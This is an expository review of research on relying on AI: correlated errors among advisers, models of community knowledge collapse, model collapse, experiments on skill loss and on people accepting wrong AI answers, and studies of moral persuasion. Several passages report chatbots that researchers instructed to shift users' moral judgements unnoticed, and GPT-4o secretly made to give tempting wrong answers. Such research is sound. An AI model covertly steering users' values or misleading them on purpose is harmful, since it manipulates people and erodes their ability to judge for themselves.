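AIs often make the same mistakes, so using several restores less of the lost reliability than it would if their mistakes differed. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, the errors of three calls to a language model were so strongly correlated that the calls were equivalent to only 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while independent calls of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

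Adding more advisers does not solve this problem. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for converting a correlated group of voters into an equivalent number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent voters. If a shared cause can push the group's average accuracy below 50%, adding voters does not remove the resulting errors. In the drainage vote, a town of a million people would still be wrong about 20% of the time if a fifth of them copied the AI.

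People who consult several AIs may misread how much the answers agree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers take each side in about 61% of cases. Some disagreement is normal, then, even among accurate, independent advisers. If advisers disagree less than their accuracy would predict, they may be making the same errors, although easy questions can also explain the agreement. Someone who gets the same answer from three assistants should be only a little more confident than after the first, unless there is reason to think that the assistants err independently.

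### How a community's knowledge can run down

The voting model holds everyone's accuracy fixed, but people who always copy may learn less, and an AI has to get its knowledge from somewhere. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model what happens to a community's knowledge over many generations when people can get personal advice from an AI.

The model includes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to the whole community, such as how drainage works and what planning policy allows. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as how a proposed scheme would affect one resident's street. Good decisions need both. In the model, context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge, just as a record of a patient's symptoms is no use to a doctor who does not understand the disease.

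A resident who works through the drainage report learns about their own street and, by explaining it to others, adds a little to what the town knows. That addition is too small to affect the resident's own decisions, so they ignore it when choosing how hard to work. Economists call an effect on others that people don't consider an externality, and this one is a learning externality. Because of it, people learn less than would be best for the community even before AI arrives.

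People in the model keep working until a little more effort costs as much as it brings them. This effort condition has the form:

marginal cost of effort = value of combining both kinds of knowledge × G(X) × gain in the chance of judging one's own case correctly

Here X measures how precise the community's general knowledge is, and G(X) is the chance that it is accurate enough to use. Effort is more worthwhile when there is more general knowledge, but better personal advice from an AI reduces its value, because a person who already has a good answer gains little by working on the question.

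X then changes from one period to the next according to the law of motion:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE(t)) + Σ²

E is the community's total effort, λ is the amount of general information each unit of effort yields, and Σ² measures how much the world changes in one period. Effort adds to the stock of general information, and then changes in the world make the whole stock less reliable.

As an invented example, suppose X starts at 5 and Σ² is 0.1. Effort must then add 5 units of precision each period (λE = 5) to keep X at 5. If effort stops, the equation becomes 1/X(t+1) = 1/X(t) + 0.1, and X falls to 3.3 after one period, 2 after three, 1 after eight and 0.5 after eighteen. The chance that general knowledge is accurate enough to use falls from 97% to 68% after eight periods and 52% after eighteen. This happens even if nobody forgets anything, because what people know goes out of date, as knowledge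 of planning policy does when the government rewrites it.

### Why better advice can leave people worse off

A more accurate AI helps people directly, but each improvement helps less than the one before because less is left to correct. Greater accuracy also leads people to make less effort, which leaves the next generation with less general knowledge. This loss does more harm as general knowledge gets scarcer. Under a technical condition on how much people initially know about their own situation, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to some point, which may be zero, and falls after it. Each person in the model does what is best for them given the knowledge they inherit, but the resulting loss of knowledge harms people who come later.

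Whether knowledge shrinks or collapses depends on whether the elasticity of effort is above or below 4. This elasticity is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its return falls by 1%. To see why the threshold is 4, suppose that general knowledge is already scarce and X falls by a further factor of 100.

1. The return to effort falls by a factor of about 10, because G(X) varies with the square root of X when X is small.
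2. The effort needed to keep X steady falls by a factor of about 10,000, because it varies with the square of X.
3. With an elasticity of 3, people cut their effort by a factor of 1,000. Effort falls more slowly than the amount needed, so knowledge eventually recovers.
4. With an elasticity of 5, they cut it by a factor of 100,000. Effort falls faster than the amount needed, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

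Below the dividing line, a community that starts with any general knowledge settles at a single positive level. A more accurate AI lowers that level, but not to zero. Above the line, a community can settle either at a high level of knowledge or at none, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. A more accurate AI raises the tipping point. Past a critical accuracy, the high level no longer exists, and every community's knowledge declines towards zero.

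This result is so severe largely because of the assumption that personal advice has no value without general knowledge. A resident who learns from an assistant that planning comments close on Friday can benefit without understanding planning law. If advice had some value on its own, losing general knowledge would still reduce welfare, but not to zero.

### Limiting accuracy or pooling knowledge

If AI advice can be too accurate, a regulator could in principle add random noise to it. Acemoglu and colleagues work out the best policy of this kind for communities above the dividing line. If general knowledge has fallen below the tipping point but could still recover without AI, the regulator first suppresses the advice completely. Once knowledge has recovered, the regulator permanently caps the accuracy of the advice at the level that maximises long-run welfare. A community that still has plenty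 of general knowledge can start with the cap, and an AI less accurate than the cap needs no noise.

This policy is best only by their standard, average welfare over an unlimited future. A temporary moratorium of any length does not lower that average, so the result would not reflect the harm to patients who went without good advice for ten years.

Pooling what people learn has no such drawback in the model. When more people share their findings, the same effort produces more general knowledge, which makes further effort worthwhile. Welfare always rises, and above the dividing line the tipping point falls. The MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, lists public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as examples of pooling in its summary. But the protection grows slowly. Once the pool is large, each tenfold increase in its size adds about the same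 amount to the AI accuracy that the community can withstand. The model also assumes that each contribution carries new information. A large forum full of answers copied from one AI would contain little information, for the same reason that 200 copiers count as one voter.

### What critics dispute

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the learning externality is real but doubt that it leads to collapse. One of their objections is that the model fixes the types of knowledge in advance. It can represent the loss of old skills but not the gain of new ones, such as framing a problem for an AI or judging its output. Acemoglu and colleagues do not really answer this objection. Their closest extension lets people partly separate the effort they put into their own case from their contribution to general knowledge. Collapse then requires a higher elasticity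 (8 instead of 4 if the link between effort and contribution is half as strong), but the types of knowledge remain fixed.

The main model also leaves out general knowledge that AI produces. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions are available to every biologist, and call this omission the model's most vulnerable assumption. They add that an assistant could help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so each hour of human effort would contribute more.

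Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this. In one extension, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in every period, so knowledge never falls to zero, though better personal advice still lowers it. In another, a more accurate AI also improves the pooling of human knowledge, and their conclusion holds only if pooling improves slowly enough. The disagreement therefore depends on how fast AI's contribution to shared knowledge grows compared with how fast its advice improves. The first extension keeps that contribution fixed while advice improves, but the same technical progress could raise both. That seems most likely in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check new results. An AI has no comparable way to discover that a footpath floods every winter if nobody reports it.

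The elasticity of effort, which is how strongly effort responds to its return, matters most, and nobody has measured it. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely. Doctors and engineers have licences, liability and reputations that keep them learning, while people who learn only to get a task done may stop quickly. They note that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, but the programmers may have moved their reasoning to private chats instead of giving it up. Liu and colleagues' finding that AI help reduces persistence is consistent with the model but doesn't measure the elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times. Even this would measure how contributions respond to AI, whereas the dividing line of 4 applies to the elasticity of effort.

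Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same age and has the same motives. Real communities include older experts whose main work is to maintain and pass on knowledge. Because they do not work for the private benefit that AI replaces, they would carry on when others stopped. In the model, their work would act like the fixed AI contribution in the extension, so knowledge could no longer fall to zero, but the level it settled at would depend on how much they contributed. With the earlier numbers, if everyone else stops and experts supply 0.1 units a period, a fiftieth of what it took to keep X at 5, X settles at about 0.95. The town avoids collapse but still loses most of its general knowledge. It also has to replace its experts, which is harder if beginners no longer do the work that trained earlier experts.

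Kallel and El Louadi think the proposed cap is politically unworkable because no company wants to make its product worse and governments would have to agree on how to measure accuracy. They consider rules for particular professions more realistic and better pooling even more promising.

### When the AI learns from people who copy it

Kallel and El Louadi also suggest testing whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people rely on it heavily. Such a study would not test the main model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which the advice stays accurate and people lose the general knowledge they need to use it. In other models, the AI can get worse, and several of these build on a puzzle that Alan Rogers described in 1988.

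Rogers' paradox arises in a model where finding something out takes effort, copying takes none, and the world keeps changing. When most people find things out for themselves, copying them works well, so more people copy. Copied information then becomes less reliable, because more of it comes from other copiers and is out of date. Copying stops spreading when it benefits people no more than finding things out for themselves. By then the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

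Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, applies this to an AI that learns from what people write. If a right answer is worth 1 and finding it takes effort worth 0.3, people who do the work end up with 0.7. People who ask the AI get an average payoff equal to its accuracy. People switch between the two until the payoffs are equal, which happens when the AI is right 70% of the time. If 5% of facts change between one version of the AI and the next, people's own findings must make up about 12% of its training text to keep it 70% accurate.

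The outcome is better when the cost of finding out varies between people. When Le spreads this cost evenly between 0 and 0.6 and lets the AI write 30% of the training text, the average payoff is 0.84, compared with 0.70 without AI, and the people who find learning hardest gain the most. The average payoff also rises, to about 0.93, if people with the original cost of 0.3 can check an answer at a cost of 0.05 and find out for themselves when it is wrong. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) likewise simulates people who can override the AI and relearn, and the paradox then disappears. These results support treating the ability to check and reject advice as a form of independence, but only if checking is easy enough for people to do it.

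Le tested the part about outdated copies on a small language model, using invented facts about where 2,000 fictional people lived. In the fastest-changing world, 40% of the facts changed between generations. Models whose training text was 30% fresh and 70% the output of earlier models named an old city for 8% or 21% of the people, depending on the training method. Models trained only on fresh text named an old city for at most 3%. The part about how people choose between asking and learning has not been tested on real users.

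Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, use a different model and find that AI can lower or raise welfare, depending on the task. In the model, pairs of people share the benefit of a joint task, and each person can do their part, hand it to an AI or do nothing. The AI's work is at best as good as a person's and gets worse as more people use it. For tasks that people would do anyway, everyone can end up worse off, because each user saves effort but slightly lowers the quality of everyone else's AI. With one set of example values, half the population comes to rely on AI, and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. For tasks that nobody would otherwise do, AI raises welfare even if its quality falls.

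By that reasoning, AI help would be a gain when it produces planning comments from people who would have stayed silent, but could be a loss when it replaces comments people would have written themselves. But both assumptions about quality may be wrong. AI already outperforms people at some tasks, and Le found that language models kept their rare words when developers retained all earlier training text instead of replacing it.

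### One AI for everyone or several local ones

Even if everyone kept learning, an AI could give some people's knowledge too much weight. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model in which everyone starts with one piece of evidence and then repeatedly averages their belief with those of the people they listen to. Beliefs converge, but well-connected groups influence the result more than their numbers justify. The paper adds an AI that averages people's beliefs, reports the average back to them and updates as their beliefs change. The lock-in hypothesis, which holds that AI could entrench the beliefs people already have, is based on the same feedback loop.

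Suppose that a majority group is twice the size of a minority, and that people are five times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to a member of the other. The majority should have 67% of the influence, in line with its numbers, but without AI it ends up with 76%. An AI that gives the majority's beliefs 60% of the weight in its training can correct this, depending on how people use it and how quickly it updates:

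| How much each group relies on the AI | AI updates quickly | AI updates slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups moderately | 68% | 63% |
| Majority hardly at all, minority heavily | 78% | 67% |

The figures show the majority's final influence, calculated from the paper's formula with invented values. An AI that updates quickly keeps 10% of its previous answer at each step, and one that updates slowly keeps 90%. With moderate reliance, people give the AI 30% of the weight in forming their beliefs. In the unequal case, one group gives it 5% and the other 90%. When the AI updates quickly and the groups use it unequally, the imbalance is worse than with no AI. The minority listens to an AI that increasingly reflects the majority's beliefs, while the majority hears little from the minority or the AI. An AI that updates slowly does better because it retains more of what people believed before they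 began to influence one another.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that if the AI updates too quickly, essentially no single choice of training weights improves on having no AI across a wide range of social networks and patterns of use, though some choices do if it updates slowly enough. Giving the minority extra weight does not reliably help, because it can overcorrect when the groups mix freely and fail when they hardly mix.

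They then compare one global AI with several local ones. Suppose residents near the wood know about the flooding and residents across town know about the shortage of homes. Training a local AI for each topic on the beliefs of the group with first-hand evidence improves what everyone learns about both topics. Replacing the local AIs with a single global one worsens learning about at least one topic, because weights that suit flooding do not suit housing.

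The comparison favours local AIs partly because of its assumptions. It assumes that each local AI learns only from people who know its topic, which requires someone to have already identified those people. It also assumes that the global AI must use the same weights for every topic. The theorem would not apply to an assistant that relied on the wood's neighbours for questions about flooding and on families waiting for homes for questions about housing, provided that their knowledge reached its training data.

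## Experiments on reasoning after AI help

In the models of shared reliance, people make less effort when an AI gives them a good answer. Researchers can test the consequences of this assumption by randomly giving some people an assistant and comparing them with people who have none. In some experiments, they take the assistant away and see what people can do alone, which measures ability. In others, they leave it in place and make some of its answers wrong, which measures how well people check them. A person may keep all their skills but not use them while the assistant is open, so the two measures can give different results.

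### When the assistant disappears

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments on people's ability to solve problems after AI help. In the first, participants were given 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One of two groups had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant only had to type "answer?" to get the answer. They then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading questions.

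| Final three problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (fractions) | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment (fractions) | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third experiment (reading) | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect because of how the researchers chose whom to analyse. To exclude people who could not do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. The AI group therefore kept the kind of weak participants that the control group lost, so it could have scored lower at the end even if the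 AI had no effect.

In the second experiment, everyone first took a three-problem pretest alone, and Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none of the problems. This time they lost about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest and removed it at the same point as the AI, in case a sudden change on the screen was enough to put people off. The gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which chance alone would still be unlikely to produce. The gap in skipping was small enough that chance could explain it.

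The reading experiment comes closest to what a resident does with a planning dispute. Each question gave two short texts and asked how the second writer would respond to the first. Two of the three final questions concerned public policy: whether protected bus lanes leave commuters worse off, and whether libraries should stop charging late fees. People who had used GPT-5 on five earlier questions did worse on the final questions and skipped more of them. Answers given in under five seconds counted as skips. This was the smallest of the three experiments, and its pretest had only one question, so it was less able to detect a difference in skill between the groups. When Liu and colleagues dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group, the gap in solving fell only from 13 points to 11.

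Lower scores after AI help may reflect missed practice rather than harm done by the AI. In the second experiment, the control group did about as well on the final problems as on the much easier pretest, presumably because they had practised on 11 problems in between. People who copied answers missed that practice. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle may not find out what they are capable of, but the experiments did not test either idea. The final problems came straight after the AI help, so we don't know whether the effect would fade within an hour or build up over years of use.

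### Asking for hints or for answers

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers, and 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not explain the difference. People who ask for hints may care more about learning and might have done better anyway. Pretest scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but three easy problems are a poor measure of motivation.

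The remaining 12% said they had not used the assistant at all, so they had worked much as the control group had. Yet they solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group. Help from the AI cannot explain that lead, so it probably reflects what sort of people chose to ignore the assistant. The results of the people who asked for hints could also reflect what sort of people made that choice.

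Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the kind of help each person gets. Bastani and colleagues did so in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), with high-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Some had open access to GPT-4, some had a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and some had no AI. According to a separate study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), open access raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, those students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. These are relative changes, so a 17% fall would take a mark of 60 down to about 50.

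The version with hints reduced the harm. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against reading this as a gain, because students with hints did better on the exam than those with open access, but no better than they would have done without AI.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identifies six experiments, including Bastani's, that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same tool. In four of them, steering people away from finished answers raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations, with a gain of 0.18 for Bastani's students. (A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to above about 58% of it.) In one of the other two, a scaffolded tutor taught students no more than ordinary ChatGPT did. In the other, written guidance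 led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. Scaffolding therefore often improves on open access, but just advising people to use an assistant well may not be enough.

The evidence from programming is similar but more limited. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied developers learning an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. Contractor and Reyes report that those who used AI scored substantially worse on a test without it. Developers who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who handed over the task or repeatedly asked for fixes, but here too the developers chose their own approach. Liu and colleagues count this study among those with small samples.

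They say the same of *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna and colleagues examined brain activity during essay writing and warned of an accumulating "cognitive debt". Its measurements are also hard to interpret, because a writer's brain may well be less active while an assistant does part of the writing, even if the writer has lost no ability. Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025) is more relevant to lasting effects because it measured performance itself. Liu and colleagues cite it as showing that undergraduates who used AI for coursework still performed worse some time afterwards.

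### Trials in which people learned more

Other experiments have found that AI help improves people's later work without AI. Contractor and Reyes ran one with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. AI was allowed only in randomly chosen computer labs. Everyone then took a test without AI. About a week later, they took a second, unexpected test and wrote another essay, both without AI.

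On the first test, students in the AI labs scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%. The evidence for the later gain is weaker, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. Graders who did not know which students had used AI also gave the AI students' second essays somewhat higher marks, with similar uncertainty.

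Cheating complicates the first result. Students in the AI labs were more likely to break the rules during the first test. When Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted doing so, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so its result is easier to trust, though less precise.

One likely reason these students gained when Bastani's lost is that most of them used ChatGPT to explain things. Of those who used it, 61% used it only for explanations, 9% only had it do the work, and most of the rest did both. Students who had it do the work submitted excellent first essays, but a week later they wrote no better than students who had never had AI. That group probably contained fewer than ten people, and they had chosen to use it that way, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the experiments that steered students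 at random.

The time students spend on a task also matters. Students at Middlebury had a fixed period, and most used all of it. Those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, students can stop as soon as they have an answer. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which the loss of exam marks was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on it as other students scored just as well. Similarly, a resident who gets a finished planning comment from AI in two minutes can choose whether to spend the rest of the evening reading the developer's drainage report.

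Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. This average covers very different kinds of help. Some experiments in this field test tutors built for teaching, and some compare AI with another form of teaching rather than with ordinary study. The average is therefore not enough to determine what happens when people use a general chatbot as they please.

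Systems designed or instructed to teach have done well in several recent trials:

- *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Both kinds of tutor saw a student's mistakes on a first test but not the questions on the second. Students learned equally well from AI and human tutors. The study also tested each AI tutor's equivalence to humans separately, without correcting for the number of comparisons, so its verdicts on individual models are less secure than the overall result.
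- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) randomised pupils revising for GCSE science, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Those who used an AI platform called Medly improved more on long written answers than those who revised as usual, in physics, chemistry and biology alike. Some pupils dropped out, the follow-up was short, and Medly paid for the evaluation.
- In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested LearnLM, a model that Google had trained for teaching, on 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who had its support went on to solve 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. Both organisations have an interest in the result, and they call the trial exploratory.

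Comparison with human tutors is a demanding test because good tutoring is known to work, but it does not show how pupils would have done if they had spent a free hour with a textbook. The GCSE trial is more informative on that point. It also tested written explanation, which is closer to civic argument than answering multiple-choice questions is.

Some evidence suggests that adults also gain from using AI at work. Contractor and Reyes describe a study by Cruces and colleagues (2026) in which adults with less education kept part of their improvement when they later worked without AI. In another study, by Autor and colleagues (2026), an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why a draft was good. If so, AI-written comments might teach experienced campaigners something but not first-time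 objectors. But the result for less educated adults suggests that people don't always need prior expertise to learn from AI help.

### Checking an assistant that may be wrong

People who can reason well alone may still accept a bad answer from an AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how often people surrender to an AI's answer instead of offloading part of the work while keeping control of the reasoning.

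Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants with access to AI could choose whether to ask GPT-4o about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

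In the first of three experiments, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to AI solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles and followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Their average confidence was 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without AI, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

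Across all the experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. In 19.7% of these cases, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle, which Shaw and Nave count as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

This classification is based on people's answers, not on a record of their thinking. Someone might have worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and then seen the AI give the same answer. Such cases are probably common, because people without AI got more than half the puzzles wrong. A rough calculation helps to separate these cases from the AI's own effect. In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points across all puzzles, including those on which people didn't consult the AI. If the advice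 affected only the puzzles on which people consulted the AI, it lowered accuracy on those by about 27 points. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the 73.2% figure might suggest.

Shaw and Nave accept that surrendering to a system that is usually right can be the best policy, and their participants did not know that this one was rigged. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both work, reports the bolder claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but results from seven puzzles cannot establish that.

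One of the other two experiments limited people to 30 seconds per puzzle, which made them less accurate with or without AI. The other paid them 20 cents for each right answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. This raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Most still followed it, but the increase suggests that many of those who followed wrong advice without the incentives and feedback could have caught the error but didn't try.

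### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI is available. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained largely on online text would be likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. After the first experiment, they showed participants one of three saved wrong answers to each question, chosen at random.

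In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, usually by saying they did not know or leaving a blank. People who could consult the AI declined only 3%. The last three experiments also recorded accuracy. Among participants with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with it got 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI. Advice that appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, had a similar effect, reducing the share of questions that people declined from 35% to 1%.

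Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results, because the advice was wrong. But the participants did not know that, and anyone who had found AI reliable on other subjects had some reason to expect a correct answer about a film. The drop in accuracy shows that some people gave up answers they would have got right, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. When the researchers tried three more advanced models, all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually good reduces people's admissions of ignorance by as much. With such advice, people might be right to answer more questions.

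Small financial incentives helped a little. In the fourth experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and saw a reminder of this beside every question. With AI available, they declined 8% of the questions, compared with 2% without the incentives, and accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. People with the same incentives but no AI declined 41% of the questions.

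### From puzzles to public questions

The experiments on fractions, film details and computer code used questions with answers that a researcher can mark. A planning dispute includes some questions of this kind, such as whether a policy that an AI cites exists, and the experiments are a fair guide to how people might handle those. The reading experiment and the GCSE trial also tested how people follow and construct an argument. None of the studies tested a trade-off without an agreed answer, such as the one between woodland and homes, or asked participants what they valued before and after using the AI.

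Motivation also differs. Liu's participants had little reason to care about fractions, whereas a resident who walks in the wood every morning may refuse to give up. But most voters know that a single vote rarely decides anything, and nobody tells them afterwards which of their beliefs were mistaken. Shaw and Nave got people to check more by combining payment with immediate feedback on each answer, and people get very little of either in politics. Programmers get more feedback, because faulty code often fails when they run it.

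The strongest reason to test people without AI, even if they will nearly always have it, is that they may need the underlying skill to notice when the AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave's experiments offer some support for this. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were more likely to reject wrong advice, and people who trusted AI more were less likely to. These correlations don't show whether losing practice at a task makes someone worse at checking an AI's attempt at it.

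The experiments also tested each person alone at a screen, usually for less than an hour. But residents have weeks to comment on a plan, and a neighbour may point out the assistant's mistakes. A more direct test would take place during a real consultation. Researchers could randomly offer residents a finished draft, a coaching assistant or no AI, and return a month later with the developer's revised plans. They could ask each resident to explain the best case against their own view and to find what the developer had changed.

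## Experiments on moral values and AI-assisted writing

An AI assistant can change a resident's values, such as how much weight they give to bats relative to homes, as well as their beliefs. To detect a change in values, researchers have to ask people what matters to them before and after they use AI, or have them judge cases with the same facts both times. Three experiments from 2026 did this, and their results differ on how long the changes last.

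### Chatbots instructed to change moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants read about eight dubious acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For each one, they rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated it again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

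When the chatbot pushed for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 (0.83 standard deviations) and was 6.8 two weeks later. When the chatbot pushed for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 (1.58 standard deviations) and was 4.7 two weeks later. Only 26 people contributed to the strictness result, because the others had rated none of these acts below 5. Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and those ratings did not fall reliably when the chatbot pushed for leniency.

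The evidence for an immediate change is stronger than for a lasting one. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift by looking at acts that participants had rated but not discussed. Straight after the chats, only the ratings of discussed acts had moved. Over the next two weeks, high ratings of undiscussed acts fell as well, which narrowed the gap between discussed and undiscussed acts. The paper's overall index of persuasion does not correct for this drift. It counts any move towards the middle as persuasion for discussed acts, but rises and falls cancel out for undiscussed ones. The paper's suggestion that the effect grew over time also has little support, since the last two sets of ratings did not differ significantly.

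Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, since participants found the persuasive and the neutral chatbot equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, because a person can like a chatbot and still notice that it is arguing for something.

In the first experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a version of GPT-4o and judged it again, with about 49 exchanges per person. The researchers randomly assigned people either a model that argued from duty, on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do, or one that argued from consequences and favoured whatever would do the most good overall. After another two weeks, everyone judged the dilemmas alone again.

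A person may accept a harmful act because they care about its good results or because they do not feel strongly about the rule against it. To separate these, ten of the dilemmas describe a harm that does more good than bad, and ten describe a similar harm that does not. A method called process dissociation then estimates two leanings:

consequences = share of non-beneficial harms rejected − share of beneficial harms rejected

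duty = share of beneficial harms rejected / (1 − consequences)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten non-beneficial harms and six of the ten beneficial ones scores 0.3 for consequences and 0.86 for duty. If a model persuades them to reject only four of the beneficial harms, their consequences score rises to 0.5, while their duty score falls only slightly, to 0.8.

Immediately after the discussions, people who had talked to the duty model scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on duty than the other group, and people who had talked to the consequences model scored 0.98 higher on consequences. A gap of 0.90 puts the average member of the higher-scoring group above about 82% of the other group. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 on duty and 0.73 on consequences. The duty gap had shrunk by about two-fifths, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight.

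The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without AI. The duty model raised duty scores by 0.77 standard deviations relative to this group, and the consequences model raised consequences scores by 0.67. The duty model also seemed to make people less willing to vote for 11 policies that it had never discussed, such as compulsory organ donation. This estimate combines the model's effect on people's moral leanings with the association between those leanings and their policy views. The researchers randomised only the model, so other factors could explain the association.

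Neither experiment fully separates values from beliefs. The Hong Kong experiment described each act in a single sentence, and to encourage leniency, the chatbot brought up motives, pressure and whether the damage could be undone. A participant might have kept the same standards but imagined a more forgivable manager. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the similar problem that people may reject a harm because they doubt it would bring the promised benefit.

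### Assistants instructed not to give advice

Most people use AI assistants that nobody has set up to change users' morals. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied a situation closer to this in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas that people had posted online for advice. In one, a person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma, then read 19 short descriptions of people with particular values and rated how much they resembled each person.

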